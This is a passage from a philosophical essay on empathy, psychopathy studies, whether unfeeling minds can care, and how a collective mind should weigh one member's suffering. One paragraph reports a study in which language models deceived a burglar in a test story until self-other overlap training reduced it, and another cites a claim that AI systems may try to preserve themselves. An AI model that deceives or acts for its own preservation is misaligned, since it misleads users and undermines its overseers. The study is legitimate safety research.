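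Jean Decety and his colleagues tested part of this account in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013). They scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 had high psychopathy scores (30 or more), 44 intermediate and 40 low. The men looked at pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined the accident happening either to themselves or to someone else.

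When the men with high scores imagined themselves in pain, they had a typical response in the anterior insula, the mid-cingulate cortex, the amygdala and other regions linked to pain and distress. When they imagined someone else in pain, their response was abnormal, and the higher a man scored on the callous and manipulative features of psychopathy, the weaker the response in his insula and amygdala. The men with high scores also had more activity in the ventral striatum, a region linked to reward. This might mean they enjoyed the thought, though the region responds to many things besides pleasure.

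A second study suggests that the difference depends on what people are trying to do. Harma Meffert and her colleagues, in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), compared 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men. The men watched short films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. At first they simply watched. Later, the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films. The researchers also touched and hit the men's own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions responded when the men felt these things themselves.

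When the offenders simply watched, those regions responded less than they did in the other men. When the offenders deliberately tried to empathise, the difference became much smaller. They seemed to have much of the ability to empathise but not to use it unless asked.

The two studies don't fit together perfectly, because the prisoners in Decety's study were also told to imagine someone else in pain. Perhaps feeling with people in a film is easier than imagining a stranger from a photograph of an injured hand, or perhaps "feel with" is a more effective instruction than "imagine". Both studies also rely on brain activity, which is a poor guide to what someone feels.

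Neither study shows that psychopaths fully understand suffering without caring about it. Decety's results suggest that their understanding is often incomplete, since they don't respond to another's pain as they do to their own. Meffert's results come closer to showing understanding without care, but the researchers didn't test whether the offenders became more willing to help once they were empathising. If the offenders had responded normally and still refused to help anyone, that would have been strong evidence against premise 2, while if they had become kinder, that would have given Roelofs some support. The offenders resemble the man who avoids imagining the person he harms, except that they may feel so little empathy unprompted that they have little to avoid.

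Psychopathy is also an imperfect test because it involves more than a lack of concern. People with psychopathy often take reckless risks, have blunted emotions and learn poorly from punishment. Someone who is hardly ever afraid may be bad at understanding fear, whether or not he cares about frightened people. This makes the link between understanding and concern easier to defend, but it also suggests another explanation for the link, in which both depend on how a mind learns what is good and bad for itself.

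### Concern as an accident of learning

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and AI, develops this explanation in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. He argues that basic empathy arises by default in brains that learn in a certain way, so it didn't need to evolve for its social benefits.

Suppose an animal has burned itself several times, and each burn had a value of −10 for it. It can't try every situation, so it learns a general rule that predicts how good or bad a new one will be. It then sees another animal burn itself for the first time. If its brain represents the two events almost identically, as a burn that happens to a body like this one, the rule will predict a value close to −10. The animal will dislike the other's burn even though it has never received a reward for helping another animal.

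The prediction is a mistake, in a sense, because the burn won't hurt the animal that is watching. Millidge thinks such mistakes are hard to avoid entirely. To prevent them, a brain would need two versions of every concept, one for itself and one for others, which would take at least twice as much storage and experience to learn.

The theory predicts that the more we represent a being as like ourselves, the more we will empathise with it. This fits the survey in which people felt they understood mammals better than fish and fish better than insects. Millidge also expects nearly all mammals to have some empathy, and cites experiments in which rats stopped pressing a lever for food when pressing it shocked another rat. He explains psychopathy as a problem with the learned rule rather than a missing empathy module. Decety's finding that the prisoners responded normally to their own imagined pain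 fits this explanation less well, unless the problem is only in how the rule extends to other people.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in the discussion below the essay. An animal that sees another get burned expects pain and then feels none. It should treat this as an error and correct its rule, until it predicts −10 only when its own body is burned. Adults haven't lost their empathy, so something must prevent the correction. Byrnes's preferred explanation is that the brain can detect when a thought is about someone else's feelings, and then withholds the error signal or uses it in some other way.

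Millidge replies that people do become less sensitive to suffering they see often. He also accepts that further mechanisms in the brain turn the initial reaction into sympathy for a friend or pleasure at an enemy's misfortune. He cites a study of Israeli and Palestinian teenagers whose brains at first responded to the pain of people on both sides. A moment later, the response to the other side's pain weakened and the response to their own side's pain strengthened.

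This brings Millidge much closer to Yudkowsky, who also thinks human sympathy needed more than the ability to represent others. They still disagree about how much evolution had to add. Yudkowsky thinks the wince at another's pain is a new adaptation, while Millidge thinks it is a by-product of how mammals learn, so evolution only had to preserve it and shape whom it is directed at.

A mind might keep wincing at others' pain without caring about it. Another commenter says he would probably be disgusted to watch hamburger meat being made, but he likes burgers, so he doesn't think about it. A mind that dislikes representing others' pain can likewise learn not to represent it. Generalising from oneself can also produce the wrong desire. An animal that likes chocolate and sees another eating some may conclude that it would be good to have that chocolate for itself.

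### Making a network treat self and other alike

Researchers have tried to produce something like Millidge's overlap in artificial neural networks, where they can vary it and see what else changes. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and his colleagues gave three language models, all now outdated, pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or someone else. They then trained each model to make its internal activity on the two prompts in a pair more similar.

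The researchers tested the effect with a story in which a burglar wants to find an expensive object and asks the model which of two rooms to search. A deceptive answer sends him to the room with the cheap object. The smallest model deceived the burglar in 73.6 per cent of cases before the training and 17.2 per cent afterwards. The two larger models always deceived him before the training, but only in 9.3 and 2.7 per cent of cases afterwards.

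These are large changes in honesty, not in concern for anyone's suffering. The honest answer may not even be the caring one, since the owner of the expensive object would presumably prefer the model to lie. The training may have taught the models to direct the burglar to the same room they would direct themselves to. A model could learn this without representing the burglar as someone with feelings.

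Much simpler networks have developed units that behave a little like mirror neurons while learning a cooperative game about a frog and a toad. These units supported cooperation, and whether they developed depended on the network's size and on a link between its representations of itself and the other player. But the game was designed to promote cooperation, so helping the other player was useful even without concern for it. A better test of concern would be a game in which helping lowers the network's own reward and brings it no benefit.

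The objection about error correction also applies to these networks. If a network does better by treating its partner's losses differently from its own, further training will tend to separate the two again. Millidge agrees that strong enough training would remove the overlap, and offers the overlap only as a starting point that designers might strengthen.

Mara's collective would face an unusual form of this problem, because the tags that tell it which pains are hers would also make it easy to learn that it is harmed by burns with her tag but not by a stranger's. A collective that kept poorer records of where its pains came from might learn this more slowly, and so might go on wincing at the stranger's burns for longer.

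## Whether a mind without feelings can care about suffering

Mara's collective might wince at a stranger's burn and leave her to deal with it. Another mind might feel nothing and fetch cold water at once. Which of them cares about her depends on what we mean by caring, and people use the word in at least three senses:

- feeling distress at someone's suffering
- having a reliable motive to relieve it
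- judging that it gives one a reason to act.

People can do any of these without the others. A man may be so upset by a stranger's crying that he crosses the road to get away. A company that insures factory workers may reliably pay for quick treatment, but only because untreated injuries cost it more. If Adina Roskies is right, the brain-damaged patients she discusses judge that they ought to help but have no motive to.

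A mind without feelings can't be distressed, so it can care about suffering only if a motive, a judgement or both together are enough without distress. Not every motive is enough. The insurer pays to prevent injuries, but it has no concern for the workers, because it would stop paying if injuries became cheap.

### Helping out of duty

Immanuel Kant is the best-known defender of helping others without sympathy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man whose own grief has left him unmoved by other people's troubles. The man still helps them because he thinks it is his duty. Kant holds that this help has a moral worth that the man's earlier, good-natured help lacked.

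Care without feelings strikes many readers as cold. The philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who thanks a friend for visiting and gradually realises that the friend came only out of duty, which makes the visit mean much less to him. The patient wanted the company of someone who likes him. If he had wanted water or more morphine, a dutiful visitor could have helped as well as a fond one. So an unfeeling mind might relieve thirst or pain completely, yet do much less for loneliness.

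Kant didn't think people could be moral without any feelings. Dineen (2018) notes in *Kant, Emotion and Autism* that modern Kantians often respond to the picture of him as a "cold hearted rationalist" by finding a place for emotions in his theory. Kant advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because such places keep sympathy alive, and he wrote that a human being without any moral feeling would be morally dead. He thought even acting from duty involves a feeling, which he called respect for the moral law.

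Kant thought that a being without feelings wouldn't need respect for the moral law, because it would have no inclinations pulling against its duty. But a Vulcan, which has no felt inclinations, may still have goals that conflict with helping someone, such as finishing a mathematical proof. Kant doesn't explain what would lead such a being to choose duty over its other goals.

### What autistic people's morality rests on

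Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that real people can have the kind of motive Kant described. Philosophers commonly attribute psychopaths' amoralism to a lack of empathy. But researchers also described autistic people as lacking empathy, and autistic people don't seem to be amoral. *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) quotes Kennett's view that some of them become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents". She concluded that respect for reasons matters more to moral agency than empathy does, and that autistic people's moral thinking supports Kant rather than Hume.

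Others have used the same picture of autism to argue that moral agency requires empathy, that autistic people have too little of it, and that they are therefore not full moral agents. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) attributes this argument to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism*, among other works. The conclusion is hard to accept because, according to *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, there is much evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding and that others are right to hold them accountable.

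Kennett avoids the conclusion by denying that moral agency requires empathy. One can also deny that autistic people lack empathy. Bird's work on alexithymia suggests that many of them share other people's pain as much as non-autistic people do. If so, Kennett loses her main example, because their conscientiousness might depend on empathy after all. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola argues along these lines. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) explains Aaltola's view that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share it, that autistic people are the reverse, and that moral agency therefore requires sharing what others feel. Semler replies that psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly, or might fall short of moral agency for some other reason, such as poor self-control.

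Victoria McGeer made a different objection in 2008. She accepted that autistic people can be moral without much empathy, but denied that reason alone moves them. Autistic people often describe a strong need for order, and some become very upset when others break rules. McGeer thinks that moral motives can come from several kinds of feeling, including a passion for order as well as care for others. A boy who protests when a classmate jumps the queue may be acting from that passion even if he feels no sympathy for the children waiting. Kennett could answer that wanting order because it is right is close to what Kant meant by respect. But the boy is still upset, so his case doesn't show that someone could be moral without feelings.

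In 1996 the psychologist James Blair found evidence that people moved by order can care about the people that rules protect, and not only about the rules. The autistic children he studied distinguished between harming someone and breaking a convention, such as by talking in class, and were more likely to think the harm would be wrong even if there were no rule against it. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* suggests that applying firm rules consistently can also help autistic people resist the influence of those around them who apply moral rules badly.

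Kennett's argument somewhat supports the idea that people can be concerned about suffering without sharing it. But it is based on autistic people, who have plenty of feelings even if some find them hard to name, so it provides little evidence about Vulcans.

### Caring without sharing the pain

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that we would treat one another better if we relied less on feeling what others feel and more on compassion guided by reason. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a vaccine that saves a large number of children but makes one child ill. We can easily empathise with the sick child, but less easily with the children who would have died without the vaccine, because nobody can say who they are. Empathy with wronged members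 of one's own group can also lead to violence against another group.

A 1995 experiment by Batson and his colleagues seems to support him. Participants heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list and could move her ahead of children who needed treatment more or had waited longer. Most who had imagined her feelings moved her up, while most who had tried to stay objective did not.

But this result is awkward for Bloom too, because by "empathy" Batson means compassion and tenderness towards someone, which is much closer to what Bloom recommends than to what he criticises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether we should expect sympathy to be any less biased than empathy. It also mentions the psychologist Jamil Zaki's more hopeful suggestion that empathy has limits partly because people are reluctant to use it. If he is right, people might learn to empathise with strangers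 instead of giving up on empathy. They would still need some other way to decide which strangers to think about, so Bloom seems right that empathy needs guidance, even if he is too pessimistic about it.

A Vulcan official whose goal was to protect as many children as possible would find the vaccine decision easy. But Bloom doesn't recommend becoming a Vulcan. The compassion he has in mind is a warm feeling towards someone that doesn't copy their pain. He argues that caring about people doesn't require sharing their suffering, but his argument doesn't settle whether it requires any feeling at all.

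### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a being couldn't be a moral agent. She thinks the same is true of algorithms, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or goes to jail. Her argument depends on these claims:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
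2. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what it means to harm someone, and one must value things.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do either.

If they are true, no algorithm that lacks feelings is a moral agent.

Véliz uses an example much like Nagel's stranger on the bus. Suppose you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. At most, its values are items on a list, perhaps with numbers showing how important they are. When people consider doing something, they imagine the results and may flinch at the thought of injuring someone, but a zombie has nothing like this to guide it.

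Véliz's third claim doesn't require helpers to have had the same pain as the person they help, since someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. She also doesn't think feeling pain is enough, because people with psychopathy feel pain and she doesn't regard them as full moral agents. She focuses on feelings instead of consciousness in general because she finds it conceivable that a being could be conscious without pleasure, pain or emotion. Her argument therefore applies to Vulcans as well as zombies.

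Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That would be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that algorithms can't be agents. A general who orders a massacre is still to blame, even though his soldiers are moral agents too. Her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is harder to defend now, because today's chatbots will often change a plan if someone points out that it would hurt a person. She could still reply that the objection works on the chatbot only as a further instruction.

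Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, extends Véliz's conclusion to every artificial system, including conscious ones. He thinks AI systems may become self-aware and try to preserve themselves. But he argues that without a central nervous system they will never feel fear in a racing heart or grief in the chest, and will never really understand suffering. He also thinks their ethics would be unreliable, because they could reverse their values in a single "processing cycle", whereas evolution has built ethical impulses into human biology.

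Stewart's main argument that engineers can't give a machine such feelings is that bodies are too complex to manufacture, so the only way to copy a human is to grow one. This shows at most that nobody can build an exact copy of a human. But a mind probably doesn't have to be a copy of ours to feel something, since there is good evidence that octopuses feel pain, and their nervous systems are very unlike ours. Stewart would need to show that only living nervous systems can produce feelings, and the complexity of ours doesn't show that.

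His point about reliability is better. A mother can't decide to stop minding when her baby screams, while a programmer might delete a machine's concern for babies in a second. But human concern can fade too, as it does in exhausted nurses, and a designer could make a machine's goals very hard to change. So feelings aren't the only thing that determines how stable a mind's concern is.

### A Vulcan on a hospital ward

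Véliz's second and third claims are easier to judge with a particular Vulcan in mind. Suppose one works nights on a hospital ward. It is conscious, and its main goal is that patients don't suffer, which it doesn't want as a means to anything else. One night, a patient who can't speak grips the rail of his bed. The Vulcan concludes that he is in pain, calls a doctor and stays until his grip loosens. It gives up an hour of work on a proof to do this, although nobody would have noticed if it hadn't come.

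Véliz is right that the Vulcan doesn't know what the patient's pain is like. Semler thinks it can still know what matters for morality. It can know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is wrong. Semler compares this to our knowledge of octopuses. We understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

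The octopus is a weaker example than Semler suggests. People who believe that octopuses suffer have been in pain themselves, and they assume that the octopus's state is bad in something like the same way. The Vulcan has to take the badness of *all* pain on trust. He is like a man blind from birth who is told that his tie clashes with his shirt. The man can believe this and change the tie, but he can't see the clash. Semler's example of Mel has a similar problem. Mel has been sad, but this doesn't mean she understands what someone with depression is going through. This shows that a little experience may not be enough, which is compatible with Véliz's view that some is necessary.

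Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, because nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness. But Semler reasonably asks why knowing that pain is bad should not be enough if one hasn't felt it. It seems to have been enough for the patient on the ward.

Véliz's claim about valuing is more doubtful. She follows Hume in holding that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act morally without passions. But Hume also described "calm" passions, such as kindness to children, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel. If a kindness that someone barely feels can make them get up at night for a crying child, it isn't clear that the feeling is what motivates them. Semler points out that a popular account of desire defines it by its role in producing action. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

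Véliz's own argument gives another reason to think that a Vulcan could want suffering to end. To show that an intelligent machine might not be moral, she relies on the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, an unfeeling mind could have the relief of suffering as its final goal. She would reply that machines have goals or drives only in a manner of speaking. This is much harder to say about the Vulcan, which is aware of its goal and gave up an hour's work on its proof to pursue it.

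She also objects that a machine would pursue a substitute for morality. If a programmer told it never to make people cry, for example, it would refuse to vaccinate children. The Vulcan would make this kind of mistake if it only wanted patients to stop gripping their beds. But it wants them not to suffer, and it treats the grip only as evidence. If it learned that some patients lie still when they are in the worst pain, it would start checking on the still ones too. Humans also rely on signs of other people's pain and can mistake a quiet patient for a comfortable one.

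The Vulcan has difficulty explaining why its goal is worth having. If someone asks why it wants patients not to suffer, rather than wanting all their beds to face north, it can answer that suffering feels terrible and the direction of a bed doesn't. This is the right answer, but the Vulcan has learned it from others, whereas anyone who has had a toothache can see the point of it immediately. If the Vulcan had started with the goal about beds, nothing in its own experience would have suggested that it was missing something important. An argument like Nagel's might persuade it that pain gives everyone a reason to act, but it would also need to be a mind that changes its goals in response to reasons.

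A mind doesn't seem to need distress to value the relief of suffering. A reliable motive is enough if it aims to relieve suffering for the sufferer's sake, and judging that suffering gives one a reason to relieve it makes the motive easier to defend and extend to new cases. A Vulcan lacks the experience from which most people learn that suffering matters. Véliz could still be right that this makes it less than a full moral agent, particularly if a moral agent must be able to discover for itself what is worth caring about.

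### Whether a company can feel guilty

Corporations are group agents that probably feel nothing as a whole. Some philosophers think that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt about its own wrongs and indignation about the wrongs of others. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that corporations can meet this requirement. On their view, a corporation has the equivalent of guilt if it has a state of its own that plays the role guilt plays in a person, whether or not that state involves any feeling.

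Suppose a drug company finds old files proving that it once hid evidence its painkiller was addictive. Everyone involved has since left, so none of the current staff has anything to feel guilty about. The company still treats the deception as its own wrong. It admits what happened, compensates the victims before any court orders it to, and changes how it reports its trials. When a competitor hides similar evidence, the company publicly condemns it and ends a profitable partnership with it, much as an indignant person might.

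If the company would have kept quiet had it been sure nobody else would find the files, its speaking up looks more like fear of getting caught than guilt. Many real apologies have this problem, but it doesn't show that a company could never respond to the wrong itself. We use much the same test for people, since we can't feel their guilt either.

A critic can reply that guilt is supposed to hurt. If a man said he had noted his crime as something to correct and felt nothing about it, we would doubt that he was sorry, even if he corrected it. Véliz argues that nobody can punish a being that neither feels nor values anything, so she would reject the company's guilt for the same reason she rejects the zombie's. Semler accepts that an account without feelings won't convince philosophers who put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility.

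How much a company's lack of feeling matters depends on what we want from guilt. The pain of guilt makes a wrong hard to forget, but a company could get some of the same effect from a deadline for making amends and money reserved for that purpose. It might even do better than a guilty person who is too ashamed to face his victims. But some victims also want the wrongdoer to feel bad about what it did to them, and a company without feelings can't. Björnsson and Hess make a good case that a company can take responsibility for a wrong, but a weaker one that it can be sorry in the way a person can.

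Unlike the Vulcan, a company also has members who know what pain is like. Semler notes that people who deny that something without feelings can be a moral agent can point to this when someone cites corporations as a counterexample. But the members' knowledge helps only if it affects what the company does. Suppose a customer rings the drug company and describes the agony of trying to give up its painkiller. The employee who answers may understand her very well. But if the only box on his form that fits is "side effect, not fatal", the people who decide what to do about the drug will learn very little of what he understood.

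## How a collective mind would weigh one individual's suffering against another's

Even if the customer's whole story reached the people in charge at the drug company, they would still have to weigh her agony against the pain the drug relieves in everyone else who takes it. A collective mind likewise has to weigh one member's suffering against that of its other members.

Suppose one more person joins Mara's collective, so that she now has 1,000 fellow members. A fault in the link will give each of them, but not Mara, an hour of mild headache tonight. The only way to prevent this is to adjust Mara's implant while she is awake, which is agonising. Call the suffering in one headache one unit. Mara would find 500 of the headaches exactly as bad as the adjustment, so the adjustment causes 500 units of suffering and prevents 1,000.

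If all this happened to one person, the choice would be easy. Someone who expected 1,000 headaches over the next few years would be sensible to accept a treatment as bad as 500 of them to prevent them all. A doctor could rightly choose it for an unconscious patient, and nobody would call that unfair to the patient on the day of the treatment. But many people would think it wrong to put Mara through the adjustment to spare 1,000 other people a mild headache each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* gives the usual reason, which is that a trade-off within a life affects one person, while a trade-off across lives affects many distinct people. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. One person's gain does not make up for another's loss, though a gain might make up for a loss within one life.

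The adjustment may also seem wrong because a mild headache is trivial compared with agony. To separate the two objections, imagine that the fault would instead give a single member 1,000 units of suffering. The harm prevented would no longer be trivial, but Mara would still suffer for somebody else's benefit.

If only the collective feels things, it is like the patient and should accept the adjustment. If the members feel things but share none of their experiences, they are like any other group of people. The difficult cases are between these two.

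### A spectator who feels everyone's pain

Utilitarians hold that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *Classical Utilitarianism*, an excerpt from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argues that they rely on an imagined spectator, impartial and sympathetic, who experiences the desires of everyone affected as if they were his own. The spectator chooses for them all as a sensible person would choose for himself, accepting smaller losses for larger gains. Rawls objects that this treats many people as one and does not take seriously the distinction between them.

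A human being can only imagine being this spectator, but a collective mind might come close to being one. If it felt both Mara's agony and the others' headaches, it would find the adjustment the lesser evil. The philosopher David Gauthier objected, much as Rawls did, that maximising mankind's well-being means supposing that mankind is a "super-person", which it is not, though the collective might be.

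This answers Rawls only if nobody but the collective feels the pain. If Mara feels it too, the collective can truthfully say that it would rather have the adjustment than the headaches, even though Mara would not. The spectator's method then correctly identifies what is best for the spectator, which the collective could easily mistake for what is best for its members.

The collective could also be impartial by asking what a member would choose if she did not know which member she was. She would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being Mara, so on average she would expect about half a unit of suffering from the adjustment and about one unit from the headaches. People often take a tiny risk of serious harm to avoid a small inconvenience, for example by crossing a busy road to buy a newspaper, so she might well choose the adjustment. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society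 in this way would be more cautious and protect whoever turned out worst off. But even if every member would have accepted the risk, Mara is the one harmed, and nobody asked her beforehand.

### How deep the boundaries between people are

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the boundaries between people are less deep than they seem. On his view, a person's existence over time consists only of a body, a brain and a series of connected experiences, memories and intentions. Nothing further, such as a soul, makes them all hers. He compared people to nations, which are real but involve nothing more than citizens living and acting together on a territory. We would help the nation where we could relieve more suffering, even if another nation's people had suffered more in earlier centuries. Parfit suggested that we might similarly come to care less about whose life a pain belongs to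 and more about how bad it is.

Parfit accepts that a benefit to strangers cannot compensate Mara, but he distinguishes compensating a burden from outweighing it. A benefit compensates her only if it comes to her, or perhaps to someone she loves, but it could outweigh her burden whoever receives it, if it matters more. So the adjustment is not necessarily wrong just because nothing compensates Mara for her agony.

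Parfit's view of persons can also support the opposite conclusion. If a child has only weak psychological connections to the adult he will become, making him suffer for that adult's sake starts to look like making one person suffer for another. We might then apply principles of fairness within lives as well as between them. Parfit thinks one could even defend the claim that no later benefit compensates for an earlier pain. In that case, fairness would require preventing the worst experiences first, and the collective should spare Mara, because no single headache is nearly as bad as the adjustment.

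Parfit argues that if persons are as he describes, it becomes more plausible to give less weight to fairness between them, though he still finds it implausible to give it none. He argues this because he thinks each life is less unified than we assume. A collective mind would be a different case, since it would unite lives that are now separate.

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) questions the step from "less deep" to "less important". Hardly anyone cares about their own future, or their children's, because of a theory about what persons are, so giving up the theory is no reason to care less. In an example Adams borrows from the philosopher Susan Wolf, parents discipline small children for the sake of the adults they will become, even though the psychological connections between child and adult are weak, and few of us think this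 irrational. Adams adds that caring about one's whole life makes it possible to marry or take out a thirty-year mortgage.

A collective whose members had never lived apart might have no such practices, and its members might care much less about their separate futures. This would weaken Adams's defence in their case, but the adjustment would hurt Mara even if she had no plans.

### People who are not naturally separate

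Tim Christie replied to Parfit in 2009 that a boundary can be shallow and still matter a great deal. Humans have separate bodies and histories, and they plan for separate futures. Christie thinks a morality for humans has to respect these facts, even if they would not hold for every possible being. To show how much depends on them, he imagines beings for whom they are false.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018) quotes his two examples. The "mergers" are like humans, except that when two unattached ones meet, they shake hands and their hands fuse for several years. Both feel pain if someone cuts the shared hand, but each keeps their own desires and intentions. Neither can guarantee the other privacy, and neither can promise to be somewhere unless the other cooperates. Nobody could justly imprison one of them for a crime committed before they met,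 because the innocent one would have to go to prison too.

Christie's second example is a "collective" whose members have separate bodies but a common mind. They share every memory, and one member's pain is also another's. If one wins the lottery, all of them are elated. Christie thinks such beings' morality would differ so much from ours that it is hard to imagine. He concludes that separateness must be morally important for beings like us.

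Christie seems to treat a fact as morally significant if our morality would have to change radically without it, and Philosophical Disquisitions doubts this test. Parfit could reply that the deepest moral facts are the same in every possible world, and that only their consequences differ. For example, if everyone were allergic to peanuts, it would be wrong to serve them at parties, but peanuts would not be morally important in themselves. Separateness might similarly matter only because it affects who gets hurt. A utilitarian could therefore accept that promising and punishment would change as Christie describes, and still adjust Mara's implant.

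The blog also asks whether the collective makes sense as described. A single thinker would have nobody to share with, so if members still share, they have kept some individuality. This matters for Mara because a mind with no separate members could treat the adjustment as a trade-off within its own life, but a group of individuals who share a great deal might not be entitled to.

If Christie is right, a different morality might suit a collective whose members are really no longer separate. But he gives the collective no reason to apply that morality to humans outside it, who are still separate from one another.

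### Sharing memories is not enough

Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts much of what Parfit says about persons but argues that persons are still separate. Parfit thinks that psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, are what matters for our concern about the future, rather than identity itself. These connections weaken over the years, which might seem to divide a life into parts. Steuwer replies that a whole life is still one unit, because what mainly matters is an unbroken chain of connections, however different its two ends may be. If you learned that you would develop Alzheimer's disease and that someone would then torture you, the disease would not make the torture any less horrifying to you.

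According to Steuwer, the connections that matter are also first-personal. I may remember hearing a friend give a speech, but not giving it, with her nerves and her view of the audience. As far as anyone knows, people cannot pass first-personal memories to one another, so no chain of them joins one person to another. Steuwer allows that two people who regularly exchanged such memories and intentions by telepathy would be strongly connected and continuous with each other. His defence of separateness is a claim about our world and may not apply to Mara's collective.

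However, Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, gives a reason to think that continuity does not by itself make two parties one. He argues that your "day self" and "night self" can be physically and psychologically continuous, and belong to one life story, but still be different units of moral concern, because they can be in what philosophers call the circumstances of justice, roughly the conditions in which parties with competing interests need fair terms. For instance, the night self may enjoy a party until 3 a.m. and leave the day self to get through work exhausted.

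Mara could similarly remember the childhoods of all 1,000 other members from the inside and still have an interest in not being the one whose implant needs adjusting. Sharing memories afterwards would not compensate her either. The others could all come to remember her agony, but their evening without a headache would give her very little to remember.

### Whether merging would make a mind impartial

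Danaher and Petersen argue that merging minds could be a moral improvement. People think of morality as impartial and unselfish, but individuals tend to favour themselves. Parfit wrote that believing in deep boundaries between people had felt like living in a glass tunnel, and that he cared more about others once he gave up that belief. The Abhidharma tradition in Buddhism blames attachment to the self for greed, pride and jealousy. Danaher and Petersen conclude that seeing everyone as part of one hivemind would be "a perfected form of impartial altruism". But they add that individualism supports virtues such as courage and charity, and they present the hivemind as only one good way to live.

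A mind that felt every member's pain as its own would have no favourites among them, and nobody would have to persuade it to help. But its help might not be altruistic, just as you are not being generous to your hand when you take it off a hot stove. If the collective helps its members only because their pain hurts it, it has no such motive to help anyone whose pain it does not feel.

Suppose engineers could stop the headaches by adjusting the implant of a stranger who has never joined the link. The stranger would suffer the same 500 units, but the collective would feel none of them. A mind that counted only the suffering it felt would strongly prefer this to adjusting Mara's implant. It would weigh its members' suffering impartially but give the stranger's no weight. A hivemind that included everyone would have no outsiders to neglect, but any smaller one would need some concern for suffering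 it does not feel.

The appeal to altruism also doesn't help a member who still suffers alone. Danaher and Petersen recognise that political regimes have sacrificed millions of people in the name of a larger whole. They reply that communists and nationalists were not trying to create a single mind, and that nobody had the technology to do so. The reply is fair, but it also shows what is wrong with sacrificing Mara if the link is weak, because declaring that people are one doesn't let one person feel another's relief.

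They also insist that joining a hivemind should require consent, and that members who remain individuals should be free to leave. Mara may have consented to join, but that doesn't mean she agreed to any operation that might later benefit the others. If the others ask her and she volunteers, the objection is much weaker, as it would be for any human who chose to suffer for others. But if the hivemind could put wishes into her head, her agreement might mean little.

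Danaher and Petersen suggest that consent may become irrelevant once people have merged almost completely, because the individual no longer has moral standing. This is plausible if Mara no longer feels anything of her own. If the link has only taken over her decisions, she can no longer refuse the adjustment but will still feel it, so she needs more protection than before.

### How much sharing changes the verdict

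So far, the fault has harmed everyone except Mara. But if the link lets members feel one another's pain, she will feel some of the headaches too. Suppose each member's total suffering is her own plus a fixed share of every other member's. The figures below are units of suffering, with and without that share.

| Share of others' suffering that each member feels | Mara, with | Mara, without | Each other member, with | Each other member, without |
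|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 500 | 100 | 50 | 100.9 |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 500 | 250 | 500.5 |
| 100 per cent | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

With no sharing, this is the original case. With complete sharing, everybody is better off with the adjustment, including Mara, who suffers 500 units instead of 1,000. She would have the same reason to accept it as the patient with years of headaches ahead, and the separateness of persons would be no objection. Mara starts to favour the adjustment when the share passes 50 per cent, because the headaches would then be worse for her.

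The two objections to the adjustment stop applying at different levels of sharing. At 10 per cent, the adjustment still leaves Mara worse off, so anyone who thinks it wrong to make her suffer for others should still object. But each of the others avoids about 51 units instead of one, so someone who objected only because a single mild headache is trivial may change their mind long before sharing reaches 50 per cent.

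It also matters who feels whose pain. If Mara felt all the others' headaches but they felt none of her agony, the adjustment would still be better for everyone. If they felt all her agony but the headaches stayed private, the adjustment would be worse for everyone, since each of the others would suffer 500 units to avoid one, and they would have a selfish reason to leave her alone. Making the others feel Mara's pain may therefore protect her, but she is compensated only if the adjustment spares her some pain that she would otherwise have felt.

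The figures depend on the assumption that pains add up, which may be false. A thousand faint headaches at once might feel like one bad headache, in which case Mara would be better off without the adjustment even if the members shared everything. The table also depends on the assumption that sharing copies a pain without reducing it. If the link instead divided each pain equally among the members, Mara and everyone else would feel about half a unit with the adjustment and about one unit without it. Nobody would be in agony, so there would be little reason to object to the adjustment.

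A collective that feels something as a whole doesn't necessarily share that feeling among its members. It might feel every member's pain while the members feel only their own. The collective would then be choosing between 500 units and 1,000, but for Mara the choice would still be between 500 and none. The collective could check whether its members share pain by asking Mara if she feels anything the next time another member has a headache.

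## Whose suffering should count, and to whom

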